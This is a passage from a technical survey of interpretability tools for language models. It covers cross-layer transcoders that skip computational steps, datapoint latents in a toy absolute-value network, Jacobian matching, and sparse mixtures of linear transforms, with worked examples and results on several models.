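Jacob Drori has tried to prevent interference during training. He uses a learned mask that switches each virtual weight on or off for all inputs, with a penalty that turns most of them off, so that each latent depends on a limited set of earlier ones. The mask also covers SAEs for the attention layers' outputs. A sparsely connected network might produce the right activations through a different computation from the original model's, so Drori also trained the same latents in the usual way, on the original model's activations, and added a loss term that ties the two versions together.

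He tested this on Pythia-70M, a six-layer model, and inspected a version in which the median latent had about 100 incoming connections. Many of the latents and connections made sense, but reconstruction was poor and a large share of the latents never fired, which also happened without the mask. A harder problem is feature splitting. A later latent that responds to animals in general may need separate connections to latents for elephants, lizards and cats, because the dictionary has no latent for "animal". Drori considered the results too ambiguous to show whether the approach works.

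### Unexplained attention

Masks and filters don't help with attention patterns, which remain unexplained here too, and sometimes the whole explanation of a behavior lies in these patterns. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a passage that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". The graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" occurred earlier, but not that the model attended to that word because it followed "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to a latent that was active on the correct option, but did not show how the model had picked out 1945.

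The research group OpenMOSS has since also replaced attention layers with sparse, interpretable units. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring interpretability results, now generates such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, with information about why each unit attends where it does.

### A circuit with two steps

A missing step inside the MLP layers is harder to notice in the graph than the omission of attention, because the remaining arrows may still add up to the right answer. To test whether CLTs omit such steps, Lange and colleagues (2026) built a network by hand so that they knew exactly how it worked (*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*).

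The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is +1 for true or −1 for false. XOR is true when its two inputs differ. There are two MLP layers and no attention. Layer 0 has four neurons:

$$\begin{aligned} e &= \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), & f &= \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1),\\ g &= \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), & h &= \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1). \end{aligned}$$

If $a$ is +1 and $b$ is −1, then $e$ is 1. If they are the other way round, $f$ is 1, and if they are equal, both are 0. The neurons $g$ and $h$ do the same for $c$ and $d$. Layer 1 has a single neuron,

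$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1),$$

which is 1 if both pairs differ and 0 otherwise. All nine quantities have their own directions in the residual stream, so there is no superposition to complicate matters.

Four binary inputs have 16 combinations, and both XORs are true in four of them. Lange and colleagues trained a CLT with 32 latents per layer on all 16 combinations. With enough pressure toward sparsity, it reconstructed both layers perfectly without activating any layer-1 latents. The layer-0 latents wrote $i$ directly through their second set of decoders.

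The example input is $a = 1$, $b = -1$, $c = 1$, $d = -1$. The table omits the rescaling that Lange and colleagues applied to the activations before training.

| | Hand-built network | Trained CLT |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | $e = \mathrm{ReLU}(1+1-1) = 1$ and $g = \mathrm{ReLU}(1+1-1) = 1$, while $f = h = 0$ | One latent fires on this combination of $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, and its first decoder gives $e = g = 1$ |
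| Layer 1 | The neuron reads $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$ and computes $i = \mathrm{ReLU}(1+0+1+0-1) = 1$ | No latent fires, and the second decoder of the layer-0 latent gives $i = 1$ |

The CLT that Lange and colleagues examined most closely had in effect learned a lookup table. Only eight of its layer-0 latents ever fired. Four corresponded to the four inputs with a true result, and the other four detected cases where one of the XORs was false. When the result was false, two or three latents fired at once, and their contributions to $i$ cancelled out.

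The simplest table of this kind needs only four latents to produce $i$:

$$\begin{aligned} i ={}& \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3) + \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-c+d-3)\\ &+ \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a+c-d-3) + \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-c+d-3). \end{aligned}$$

Each term is 1 on exactly one of the 16 inputs and 0 on the rest. The formula gives the same outputs as the hand-built network without computing either XOR.

The hand-built network computes its answer in two steps, with the layer-1 neuron depending on the results of layer 0. When Lange and colleagues cut the connection between the two layers, the network could no longer compute the answer. This ablation rules out the defense of the CLT that the two layers really work as one, which is the situation CLTs are meant to simplify.

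Per-layer transcoders also reconstructed the network perfectly, but they kept both steps. The layer-1 transcoder could also read $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, which remain in the residual stream, but it put weight only on $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$. Its latents fired only when the whole expression was true.

### Why shortcuts are cheap

Lange and colleagues argue that the CLT learned the shortcut because its loss favours it. A per-layer transcoder has to activate a latent at layer 1 to produce $i$, but a CLT can produce it by adding one more decoder vector to a latent that is already active at layer 0. If the CLT limits the number of active latents directly, as TopK does, the extra vector does not count towards that limit.

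The penalty that Ameisen and colleagues use depends on decoder size only through the length of the joined vector. Suppose a latent has an activation of 1 and writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers. The joined vector has length $\sqrt{1^2+1^2} \approx 1.41$, whereas if two separate latents each wrote one of these vectors, the lengths would sum to 2. With nine layers, the figures are 3 and 9. In general, for $N$ decoder vectors of equal length, the penalized length grows like $\sqrt{N}$ if they belong to a single latent and like $N$ if they belong to separate ones.

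The tanh function reduces the penalty on the shortcut further. With $c = 1$ and $\lambda = 1$, a latent that writes to one layer has a penalty of $\tanh(1) \approx 0.76$, and a second decoder raises this to $\tanh(1.41) \approx 0.89$. The extra decoder adds 0.13, while a second latent would add another 0.76.

However, shallow networks usually need many more units than deep ones to compute the same function, so skipping steps should become less efficient as problems grow. Lange and colleagues accept that a lookup table for 16 inputs is far easier to learn than one for natural language, and that a CLT trained on a real model might have to keep more of the intermediate steps. They still expect some steps to disappear, because the penalty for extra decoders stays low.

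They suggest adding up the lengths of the decoder vectors separately, which would make the penalty on $N$ decoders about as large as the penalty on $N$ latents. They had not tried this, but someone who had tried a similar penalty on Qwen 3 models replied that it made little difference to how active latents were spread across layers. Another proposal is to let each latent write only to the next few layers. In an 80-layer model, a limit of five layers would cut the number of decoder matrices from 3,240 to at most 400, but a CLT could still skip steps within those five layers.

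### Evidence from GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B

Nobody has a complete account of the true circuits in a real language model, so the evidence there is indirect. If CLTs shift computation into early latents, more latents should be active in early layers than in late ones. Lange and colleagues trained a CLT on GPT-2 small with about 10,000 latents per layer, tuned so that an average of 12 to 15 were active per layer. Layer 0 often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers. They also trained per-layer transcoders under the same conditions, with a loss summed over all the layers, and found similar numbers of active latents throughout. This control suggests that the imbalance comes from the cross-layer decoders and not from GPT-2 itself.

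The pattern is different in a larger model. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained CLTs for the 36-layer Qwen3-8B, with the division of 360 active latents per token among the layers determined during training. The middle layers, which are the hardest to reconstruct, received the most, with a peak of 14.4 at layer 16. Layer 3 received 13.8 even though its output is easy to reconstruct, and the last layer received only 0.9. Zhuo and colleagues give the same explanation as Lange and colleagues, that early latents can write to later layers with little extra overhead. The steep concentration at layer 0 may therefore be particular to GPT-2 small or to that training setup, but in both models early latents seem to do some of the reconstruction that latents in the last layers would otherwise do.

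Lange and colleagues compared attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B from a publicly available CLT and from Google DeepMind's per-layer transcoders. They ran 60 prompts, a third of them memorised texts, and added up the positive contributions to the most likely next token, layer by layer. The total grew steadily with depth for the per-layer transcoders, while nearly all of it came from layers 0 and 1 for the CLT.

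This comparison is weaker than the one on GPT-2 small. Different groups trained the two dictionaries, so the cross-layer decoders may not be the only difference. The calculation also assigns all of a latent's output to the layer where it reads, so even a perfectly faithful CLT would shift some of the total toward earlier layers.

### The licence text

The two kinds of graph can also support different explanations of the same behaviour. The MIT licence, a common software licence, contains the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". Gemma 2 2B has memorised this phrase and predicts "sell" with near certainty. Lange and colleagues asked whether the model's general knowledge of language contributes to this prediction.

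In the graph from per-layer transcoders, one group of late latents promotes forms of the word "sell", and another promotes present-tense verbs after a list of such verbs. Together they produce the answer. The verb latents also fire on text other than the licence. Lange and colleagues had a language model write 20 new prompts with lists of verbs and 20 without. The latents fired as expected on 11 of the prompts with lists and on none of the others. Pushing the latents in the negative direction changed Gemma's prediction from "sell" to "selling". On a made-up licence, it moved the predictions toward words such as "publishing" and "printing".

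They found no counterpart to the verb latents in the CLT's graph. The graph had a group for "sell" and a latent for the commas in this particular list, and these connected mainly to latents in layers 0 and 1 that identify single tokens or fire almost everywhere. Someone with only this graph would conclude that the model had memorized the sentence.

The steering results favour the first account because they show that the direction for present-tense verbs affects Gemma's own predictions, both on the licence and on new text. They don't prove that the rest of the per-layer graph is right. Lange and colleagues concede that Gemma may use a lookup table here, in which case the CLT would be correct and the per-layer transcoders would have added structure that Gemma doesn't have.

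Broader tests don't show that CLTs are less faithful overall than per-layer transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues changed a latent's activation in both the local replacement model and the original model, then compared the effects on later layers. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means they point in the same direction), but the agreement got much worse over several layers. Per-layer transcoders had broadly similar cosine similarities. Their errors were smaller than the CLT's immediately after the change but then grew slightly faster. The CLT's missing steps may be a weakness that these average scores don't detect.

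### Whether the steps matter if the answers are right

One commenter on the work thought that a circuit with the wrong steps is a problem only if it leads researchers to expect the wrong behaviour on inputs unlike the training data. The commenter suggested giving the Boolean network inputs other than +1 and −1.

Such a test could reveal a difference between the four-latent lookup table and the hand-built network. They agree on all 16 original inputs. But when $a = 2$, $b = -1$ and $c = d = 1$, the network computes $e = 2$ and $f = g = h = 0$, so $i = 1$, while every term in the lookup table is 0.

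Lange liked the suggestion and thought it might be connected with the observation that CLTs do badly on memorised text, which ought to be the easiest kind. But he regards faithfulness as a stronger requirement than correct prediction. Two models could multiply any pair of numbers perfectly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. Their outputs would match on every new input, even though their circuits differ. Another commenter wondered whether the missing step mattered when a single layer could do the whole task. Lange replied that a CLT is meant to show how the original model solved it.

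The commenter's standard is reasonable for someone who only wants to predict a model's outputs. It is less suitable for someone who wants to change the model, because an edit to one layer gives later layers inputs they have never had, even when the prompt is ordinary. In the traced example, setting $e$ to zero after layer 0 leaves the layer-1 neuron with $0 + 0 + 1 + 0 - 1 = 0$, and the hand-built network's answer changes from true to false. The CLT's circuit has no path from $e$ to $i$, so it predicts that the answer will stay the same.

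## An absolute-value network: the right output from the wrong mechanism

The per-layer transcoders in the Boolean experiment kept both of the network's steps, but a transcoder can also go wrong within a single layer. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) demonstrates this with a network that fits on one line. Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, calls the note very preliminary and asks readers to give its results about as much weight as a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

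### Two neurons for each coordinate

The network replaces every number in its input with its absolute value, using two ReLU neurons per coordinate:

$$y_i = |x_i| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

If $x_i$ is −0.4, the first neuron outputs 0 and the second outputs 0.4. An earlier article in the Transformer Circuits Thread also used the absolute value function, to study how a network computes when it has too few neurons. Olah's network has enough neurons, so there is no superposition, and a faithful transcoder would have one latent for each neuron.

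In the training data, each coordinate is either 0 or a random number between −1 and 1. On this data, transcoders recovered the network's neurons almost exactly. Olah used a tanh penalty, as Ameisen and colleagues did for the CLT. With the simpler penalty on the sum of activations, the spare latents became duplicates.

### One input, repeated

Olah then made a single input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$, recur throughout the training data. The network does nothing special with $p$. Three of its neurons fire, one for each 1, and the output is $p$ again. But the transcoder learned a latent whose contribution to the output had the form

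$$p\;\mathrm{ReLU}(s\,p\cdot x - b),$$

where $s$ and $b$ are constants. It fires on $p$ and writes $p$. Olah calls it a datapoint feature, or in more cautious terms a datapoint latent.

The name comes from *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023), in which Henighan, Carter and colleagues trained small networks on limited data and found that the networks represented whole training examples instead of general features. Adam Jermyn extended this with a training set of 30,000 examples in which one appeared five times. The repeated example replaced one of the five general features that the network would normally have learned.

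In those experiments the network itself had memorised the example, so a latent for it would have been a correct description, but Olah's network has memorised nothing. A datapoint latent looks the same in either case, so it is hard to interpret in a transcoder for a real language model. The MIT licence, for example, is the sort of text that recurs word for word in training data, so some of the memorisation in the CLT's graph might have happened in the CLT and not in Gemma 2 2B.

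### Why memorising pays

Olah gives two necessary conditions for a transcoder to learn a latent like this. The data point must be repeated in the transcoder's training set, and training must push the latents to be sparse. When Olah varied the amount of repetition and the sparsity pressure, the product of the two determined whether datapoint latents formed.

An invented latent with round numbers shows why:

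$$f(x) = p\;\mathrm{ReLU}(p\cdot x - 2).$$

At $p$, the dot product is 3, the activation is 1 and the output is exactly $p$. Only one latent is active, compared with three in the faithful transcoder. If $p$ makes up a fraction $r$ of the training data and each active latent adds a sparsity penalty of $\lambda$ to the loss, this lowers the average loss by $2r\lambda$.

If the penalty multiplies each activation by the length of the decoder vector, the saving is smaller but remains, for the same reason that extra decoders added little to the CLT's penalty. The latent that writes $p$ has a penalty of $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$, compared with 3 for the three ordinary latents combined.

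The invented latent also adds little error on other inputs, because it fires only when the first three coordinates add up to more than 2. Even when all three are nonzero, this happens by chance in only about one in 48 inputs.

The three ordinary latents also fire on $p$, so adding a datapoint latent would double the output to $(2, 2, 2)$. Training avoided this in Olah's run with light repetition, in which $p$ made up 5% of the data. The transcoder learned a datapoint latent, and the ordinary latents for the first three coordinates rotated so that they no longer fired on $p$. As a crude illustration, a latent for the first coordinate could have the encoder vector $(1, -\tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$. It gives 0 on $p$ and the correct 0.8 on $(0.8, 0, 0)$, but it wrongly gives 0.4 on $(0, -0.8, 0)$, so memorising one input can distort how the transcoder handles others.

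To detect memorisation, Olah measures how far a latent's output at $p$ extends in the direction of $p$, then subtracts the largest of the output's first three coordinates, counting negative results as zero. The invented latent scores $\sqrt{3} - 1 \approx 0.73$, and a latent that writes only to the first coordinate scores 0. Olah calls the measure crude, but it is adequate when the repeated input is known in advance.

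### A small change to the input

The datapoint latent makes no error at $p$ itself, so the training loss at $p$ can't expose it. A nearby input can. Continuing the illustration, lower the first coordinate to 0.9:

| First three coordinates of the input | Network's output | Latent's output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) |

The change reduced all three of the latent's outputs, because its activation depends on the sum of the coordinates. The Jacobians at $p$ show the same thing without a second input. On the first three coordinates, they are

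$$J_{\text{network}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{latent}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each row describes one output and each column one input. Every output depends only on its own input in the network, but equally on all three inputs in the substitute. Anyone who traced a circuit through this latent would wrongly conclude that the second output is 1 partly because the first input is 1. If each matrix is treated as a list of nine numbers, the cosine similarity between them is $3/(\sqrt{3}\times 3) \approx 0.58$.

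### Describing contents and describing causes

Olah writes that researchers, Olah included, underestimated how much changed when they moved from SAEs to transcoders. An SAE models representation. If its latents have clear meanings and account for the activations, it validly describes what the activations contain. That description may not help explain the network's computation, but Olah thinks it won't mislead anyone. A transcoder models computation, and it can have clear latents and low error on its training data while computing the output differently from the original, so the two may behave differently on unfamiliar inputs.

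If an SAE trained on the output of the absolute-value network's layer had a latent for $p$, a researcher who saw it fire would correctly conclude that the output contained $p$. A transcoder latent for $p$ also implies that the layer produced $p$ by recognising the whole pattern, which the layer doesn't do.

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) come close to the opposite view. They argue that an SAE can reach a low error with latents that are geometrically convenient but unfaithful, while a transcoder can't, because it has to reproduce the layer's behaviour across the input distribution. They trained a five-layer language model on children's stories with only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer active at a time, which made the neurons much easier to interpret. They then trained an SAE and a transcoder on one layer, each with 8,192 latents and 8 active, and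 matched each neuron to the latent with the most similar output vector. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE.

This is good evidence that transcoders come closer than SAEs to a layer's real parts, but Olah's example shows that the stronger claim is wrong. Even in the experiment itself, the transcoder's reconstruction error was only about 1%, but its average match with the neurons was just 0.709. That average could combine many exact matches with many misses, but the transcoder still reproduced the output almost perfectly without recovering all the right vectors.

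Olah thinks there is a limit to how far an unfaithful transcoder can depart from the model's mechanism, because each transcoder has to predict the real output of its layer using only one nonlinearity. He compares this to forcing two sorting algorithms to have the same memory contents after every step, which would probably force them to be the same algorithm. The limit is looser for a CLT, which in the Boolean experiment produced the right output at every layer but left out the computation that connects the layers.

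Olah treats simplicity as a separate concern from faithfulness. If a network represents something as a continuous, multidimensional feature, a transcoder might approximate it with many separate latents. This makes the network harder to understand, but the explanation can still be true. Olah worries more about faithfulness because much of the reason for doing this work is to produce explanations that researchers can trust.

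### The Jacobian as a standard form of the weights

A natural way to compare two mechanisms is to compare their weights, but different weights can do the same thing. Olah's solution is to compare Jacobians. For a ReLU layer,

$$J(x) = \sum_{i\ \text{active at}\ x} w^{\text{out}}_i\,(w^{\text{in}}_i)^{\top}.$$

Each term is a matrix made from one neuron's outgoing and incoming weights. Reordering the neurons only reorders the sum, and doubling a neuron's incoming weights while halving its outgoing weights leaves its term unchanged. The Jacobian is therefore the same for all these equivalent networks, which is why Olah regards it as a natural canonical form of the weights. Because the sum includes only active neurons, the Jacobians at many inputs also show which neurons fire together, which the weights alone don't reveal.

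The Jacobian's size depends only on the number of inputs and outputs, so it can be used to compare networks with different architectures, as *Knowledge Transfer with Jacobian Matching* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2018) proposed. For example, an MLP layer in GPT-2 small and its much wider transcoder both have a 768 by 768 Jacobian.

One input is rarely enough to identify the mechanism. At $p$, the network's Jacobian on the first three coordinates would be the same if its neurons read any other three perpendicular unit directions and wrote back along them. An input such as $(0.5, 0, 0)$ distinguishes these possibilities because only one neuron fires. Olah's argument therefore concerns the Jacobian as a function across data points and is limited to single layers.

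Srinivas and Fleuret also proved a result that clarifies what a Jacobian comparison measures. If $T$ is the original network, $S$ is the substitute and $\xi$ is random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each coordinate, then for small $\sigma$

$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\,\lVert T(x+\xi) - S(x+\xi)\rVert^2 \approx \lVert T(x) - S(x)\rVert^2 + \sigma^2\,\lVert J_T(x) - J_S(x)\rVert_F^2.$$

The last term, a squared Frobenius norm, is the sum of squared differences between the matrices' entries. For the invented latent at $p$, the first term on the right is 0 and six of the matrices' entries differ by 1, so noise of 0.1 produces an expected squared error of about $0.01 \times 6 = 0.06$ on those three coordinates. The training data contained exact copies of $p$, and slightly altered copies would have revealed this error.

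Srinivas and Fleuret's result means that the Jacobian test still tests behaviour, both on the data and on inputs very close to it. It could not distinguish Lange's two multiplication methods, which give the same output for every input. This limitation matters less within one ReLU layer, because there are no intermediate steps that could differ.

### Matching the Jacobian during training

If the wrong mechanism has the wrong Jacobian, training can penalise the difference. Olah adds the term

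$$\lVert J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{transcoder}}\rVert_F^2$$

to the transcoder's loss and calls this Jacobian matching. Calculated directly, it would be extremely expensive. For GPT-2 small, each Jacobian has 589,824 entries and changes with every token.

There is a much cheaper estimate. Let $A$ be the difference between the two Jacobians, and let $v$ be a vector of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Then

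$$\mathbb{E}_v\,\lVert A v\rVert^2 = \lVert A\rVert_F^2.$$

In the example, $A$ has zeros on the diagonal and, up to sign, ones everywhere else, so the right-hand side is 6. Suppose each entry of $v$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Of the eight possible vectors, the two whose entries all have the same sign give $Av$ a squared length of 12, and the other six give 4. The average is $(2 \times 12 + 6 \times 4)/8 = 6$, which equals the right-hand side. The vector $Av$ is the difference between the two layers' responses to a small step along $v$, and standard training software can calculate it without constructing either matrix.

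Czarnecki, Osindero and colleagues (2017), in *Sobolev Training for Neural Networks*, had used the same shortcut for a different purpose. They trained networks to match a target function's slopes as well as its values, which helped the networks copy game-playing agents more accurately, especially when data was scarce.

The penalty largely fixed the problem in Olah's transcoder. The datapoint latent disappeared even though $p$ was still repeated, but the latents for the three coordinates involved remained slightly rotated. Olah presents this as a sign that progress is possible and doesn't claim that Jacobian matching is the ideal solution.

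Czarnecki and colleagues proved that for any finite set of points, and any choice of values and slopes at those points, some ReLU network has exactly those values and slopes. A perfect match on the training data therefore doesn't guarantee a match on the inputs in between, though a transcoder with few active latents is more constrained than the networks in the proof.

### Ways around the penalty

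A transcoder could also satisfy the penalty without learning the right mechanism. Olah compares this to gradient masking, a problem from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a model. Attackers often use gradients to find these alterations. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) explains that gradient masking deprives attackers of useful gradients but is known to be an incomplete defence.

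In a transcoder, the trick is to combine large weights with a very negative offset. For example, the latent $\mathrm{ReLU}(10x - 9.99)$ has an activation of only 0.01 at $x = 1$, so it hardly affects the output or a penalty on the sum of activations. But its slope is 10, so it can change the Jacobian greatly. A true count of active latents would count it as much as any other active latent. Olah found that the tanh penalty helps significantly because it is closer to such a count. If the penalty is $\tanh(100z)$ for an activation $z$, this latent adds 0.76 to the total, and the most any latent can add is 1.

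Olah also suggests penalising each latent's contribution to the Jacobian. For an active latent, this is the length of its encoder vector times the length of its decoder vector. The product takes little compute to calculate and would be large for a latent with a slope of 10.

### When an exact match is the wrong target

Superposition complicates the goal. Suppose a network spreads one feature over ten neurons, each of which also helps to represent other things. When that feature is present alone, all ten neurons fire and each adds a term to the Jacobian. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix responds along each of a set of perpendicular input directions, and Olah expects this Jacobian to have one large singular value and nine small ones. The large one corresponds to the feature, and the small ones are side effects of sharing neurons. A transcoder that reproduced all ten would be modelling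 interference along with the mechanism, so Olah wants training to encourage a closer match without expecting a perfect one.

This makes a Jacobian score hard to interpret. A low similarity could mean that a transcoder has correctly left out interference or that it has learned the wrong mechanism. A middling score doesn't show that the mechanism is right, since the invented latent reaches 0.58 at $p$ with a plainly wrong mechanism. The same ambiguity affects measurements on language models. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues found that transcoders' scores seemed to fall as the transcoders grew, and Shabalin and Piotrowski measured a similarity of about 0.3 in Gemma 3 4B.

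## Linear transforms in place of transcoder latents

The finding that Jacobian scores fall as transcoders grow comes from a 2025 Anthropic note about a different kind of substitute layer. In it, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues argue that transcoders split a model's computation into too many small pieces. A latent can only add a multiple of one fixed vector to the output, so a transcoder may need a separate latent for every distinct result. The researchers propose a sparse mixture of linear transforms (MOLT), which replaces the latents with small matrices that each apply a linear map to certain inputs. They describe their results as preliminary.

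### Addition by lookup table

Their main example of shattering is addition. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used a CLT to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=". The graph has two parallel paths, one that estimates the sum as near 92 and one that works out its last digit. The second path runs through the latent that Ameisen and colleagues also describe, which links last digits of 6 and 9 to sums ending in 5.

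This latent affects the model's behaviour well beyond arithmetic problems. It fires in tables of astronomical measurements where a period of about 39 minutes starts at minute 6. It also fires in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, because the publication year, 1995, is the sum of 36 and 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When the researchers swapped the latent for one that adds 9 and 9, Haiku predicted 1998.

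A lookup table is an inefficient way to describe addition, though. There are 100 pairs of last digits, or 55 if order doesn't matter, and separate latents don't show what the pairs have in common. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a more compact structure in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. All three models represent numbers on a kind of helix, in which one coordinate grows with the number and the others move around circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. To check that GPT-J uses this structure, they gave it a problem with the wrong first number and inserted a helix approximation of the right one. This raised the score of the right answer by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the full activation.

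On the circle with period 10, each step from one digit to the next is 36°. The digit 6 is at 216° and 9 is at 324°. Together they make 540°, which is the same position as 180°, where 5 is. If the two digits have angles $\alpha$ and $\beta$, then

$$\begin{pmatrix}\cos(\alpha+\beta)\\ \sin(\alpha+\beta)\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}\cos\beta & -\sin\beta\\ \sin\beta & \cos\beta\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\cos\alpha\\ \sin\alpha\end{pmatrix}.$$

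The matrix depends only on the second digit, so one matrix can add 9 to any last digit. Ten matrices cover all 100 pairs, as long as each is active only for its own digit.

It's less certain that Haiku adds this way. Kantamneni and Tegmark didn't study Haiku, and they cite earlier work by Nikankin and colleagues, which concluded that language models do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics in particular neurons instead of a single algorithm. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) partly supports both views, since it traces most of one Llama layer's work on addition to 28 neurons, which fall into groups by period. The lookup latents may be fragments of a rotation, or they may be closer to Haiku's real method than the geometry suggests.

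### A gate and a small matrix

A MOLT learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, as a transcoder does. Its formula is

$$f(x) = \sum_t \phi(e_t\cdot x - b_t)\;U_t V_t\,x.$$

The first factor is a gate that uses the vector $e_t$, the offset $b_t$ and the nonlinearity $\phi$ to determine when transform $t$ is active and how strongly. $V_t$ then reduces the input to $r$ numbers, and $U_t$ expands these into an output vector. The transform therefore has rank at most $r$, meaning it can write to at most $r$ independent directions. A transcoder latent has the same kind of gate but multiplies it by a fixed decoder vector. In the addition example, a gate could detect that the second number ends in 9, and a rank-2 transform could then rotate the representation of the first number's last digit by 324°. A skip transcoder also contains a linear map, but only one, and it is active on every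 input.

The simplest version of the sparsity penalty is

$$\lambda\sum_t \lVert U_tV_t\rVert_F\;\phi(e_t\cdot x - b_t),$$

and a tanh version is also possible. Without the Frobenius norm, training could lower the penalty by shrinking a gate and enlarging its matrix to compensate, which would leave the output unchanged.

A transform has many more weights than a latent. In a residual stream with $d$ dimensions, a latent has $2d$ weights and a transform of rank $r$ has $(2r+1)d$, so a transform of rank 32 has as many weights as 32.5 latents. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, the best results came from a mixture of five sizes, from rank 512 down to rank 32, with twice as many transforms each time the rank halved. This gives each size nearly the same share of the weights. With these proportions, a MOLT with as many weights as a transcoder with 10 million latents would have about 120,000 transforms.

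### The rank limit

A transcoder's Jacobian, like a ReLU layer's, is a sum with one term, $d_i e_i^{\top}$, for each active latent. Each term has rank one because all its columns are multiples of $d_i$, so the rank of the sum can't exceed L0.

For a MOLT, the product rule gives two terms per transform, one from the linear map and one from the change in the gate. If $g_t$ is the gate's value and $g_t'$ is its slope, then

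$$J(x) = \sum_{t\ \text{active}} \Big(g_t\,U_tV_t + g_t'\,(U_tV_t x)\,e_t^{\top}\Big) = \sum_{t\ \text{active}} U_t\Big(g_t V_t + g_t'\,(V_t x)\,e_t^{\top}\Big).$$

Everything in the last bracket passes through $U_t$, which has only $r$ columns, so each active transform adds at most $r$ to the rank, even when its gate is changing.

The limit on rank also limits the cosine similarity with the original layer's Jacobian. Shabalin and Piotrowski calculate the ceiling from the original Jacobian's singular values $\sigma_i$, in descending order. The best matrix of rank $k$ has a similarity of

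$$\sqrt{\sum_{i\le k}\sigma_i^2 \Big/ \sum_i \sigma_i^2}.$$

Suppose that a layer with 768 dimensions responds equally strongly in every direction:

| | 3 active latents | 3 active transforms of rank 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest possible rank of the Jacobian | 3 | 96 |
| Highest possible cosine similarity | $\sqrt{3/768} \approx 0.06$ | $\sqrt{96/768} \approx 0.35$ |

Real layers don't respond this evenly, so the limit is looser in practice. The transcoder for Gemma 3 4B that scored about 0.3 has 47 active latents on average, in a stream with 2,560 dimensions. If the layer responded evenly, the transcoder could not have scored above about 0.14.

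A substitute layer can also have a low-rank Jacobian and still produce accurate outputs. Boix-Adsera (2025), in *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM*, considers a layer that copies its input, where every input has a 1 in one position and zeros elsewhere. A substitute with one neuron per position can copy these inputs perfectly with only one neuron active for each input. Its Jacobian has rank one, while the copying layer's has full rank. In 768 dimensions, the cosine similarity between the two Jacobians is $1/\sqrt{768}$, or about 0.04.

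Boix-Adsera proved that this depends on the inputs being sparse combinations of dictionary vectors. On Gaussian noise, a sparse substitute needs at least $d/2$ active neurons to be accurate, unless it has an enormous number of possible combinations to choose from. Experiments on Pythia-410M and Gemma 3 270M agree with the theory. On real activations, sparse substitutes sometimes fitted an MLP layer as well as ordinary MLPs with eight times as many active neurons, but this advantage largely vanished on Gaussian inputs with the same mean and covariance.

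The rank limit should therefore matter most when an activation departs from its usual sparse patterns, such as when researchers change it to test a circuit.

### Results on two Anthropic models

Lindsey, Chen and colleagues trained MOLTs and transcoders on the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, with equal numbers of parameters at each size. At a given L0, the MOLTs had a much lower reconstruction error. The smallest MOLTs did better than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much compute (32 times as many parameters and 32 times as many training steps). The largest transcoders, with about 10 million latents, seemed to have nearly stopped improving, although the researchers say poor tuning could be the reason.

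The size of this advantage is partly due to L0 counting an active transform the same as an active latent. Fifty active latents use $100d$ weights on a token, while fifty active transforms use at least $3{,}250d$. The true figure is higher because transforms of high rank tend to be active more often. A MOLT and a transcoder with the same L0 are therefore not equally simple. But this objection doesn't apply to the total number of parameters, where the smallest MOLTs had a 32-fold disadvantage.

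The researchers compared the Jacobians of MOLTs and transcoders with those of the original layer on the 18-layer model from *Circuit Tracing*, but had not yet done so on Haiku. At the same L0, MOLTs had a substantially higher cosine similarity with the original layer than transcoders did. As the dictionaries grew, the similarity declined for transcoders but stayed more stable for MOLTs.

Lindsey, Chen and colleagues attribute the MOLTs' higher scores to rank. Rank can explain why transcoders score low, but not why larger ones score lower, since transcoders with the same L0 have the same limit on rank. Perhaps a larger dictionary has room for more lookup latents and memorised inputs, which can give the right output with the wrong Jacobian, but the experiment doesn't test this.

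Later measurements also suggest that rank is only part of the problem. For transcoders on three sizes of Gemma 3, Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the original layer's most active neurons, as many as the transcoder had active latents. Each neuron, like each latent, contributes a matrix of rank one, so the rank limit is the same. In late layers, the neurons' Jacobians were closer to the full layer's than the transcoders' were, by 0.1 to 0.2. The best possible matrix of that rank would have done only a little better than the neurons.

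### What a transform does

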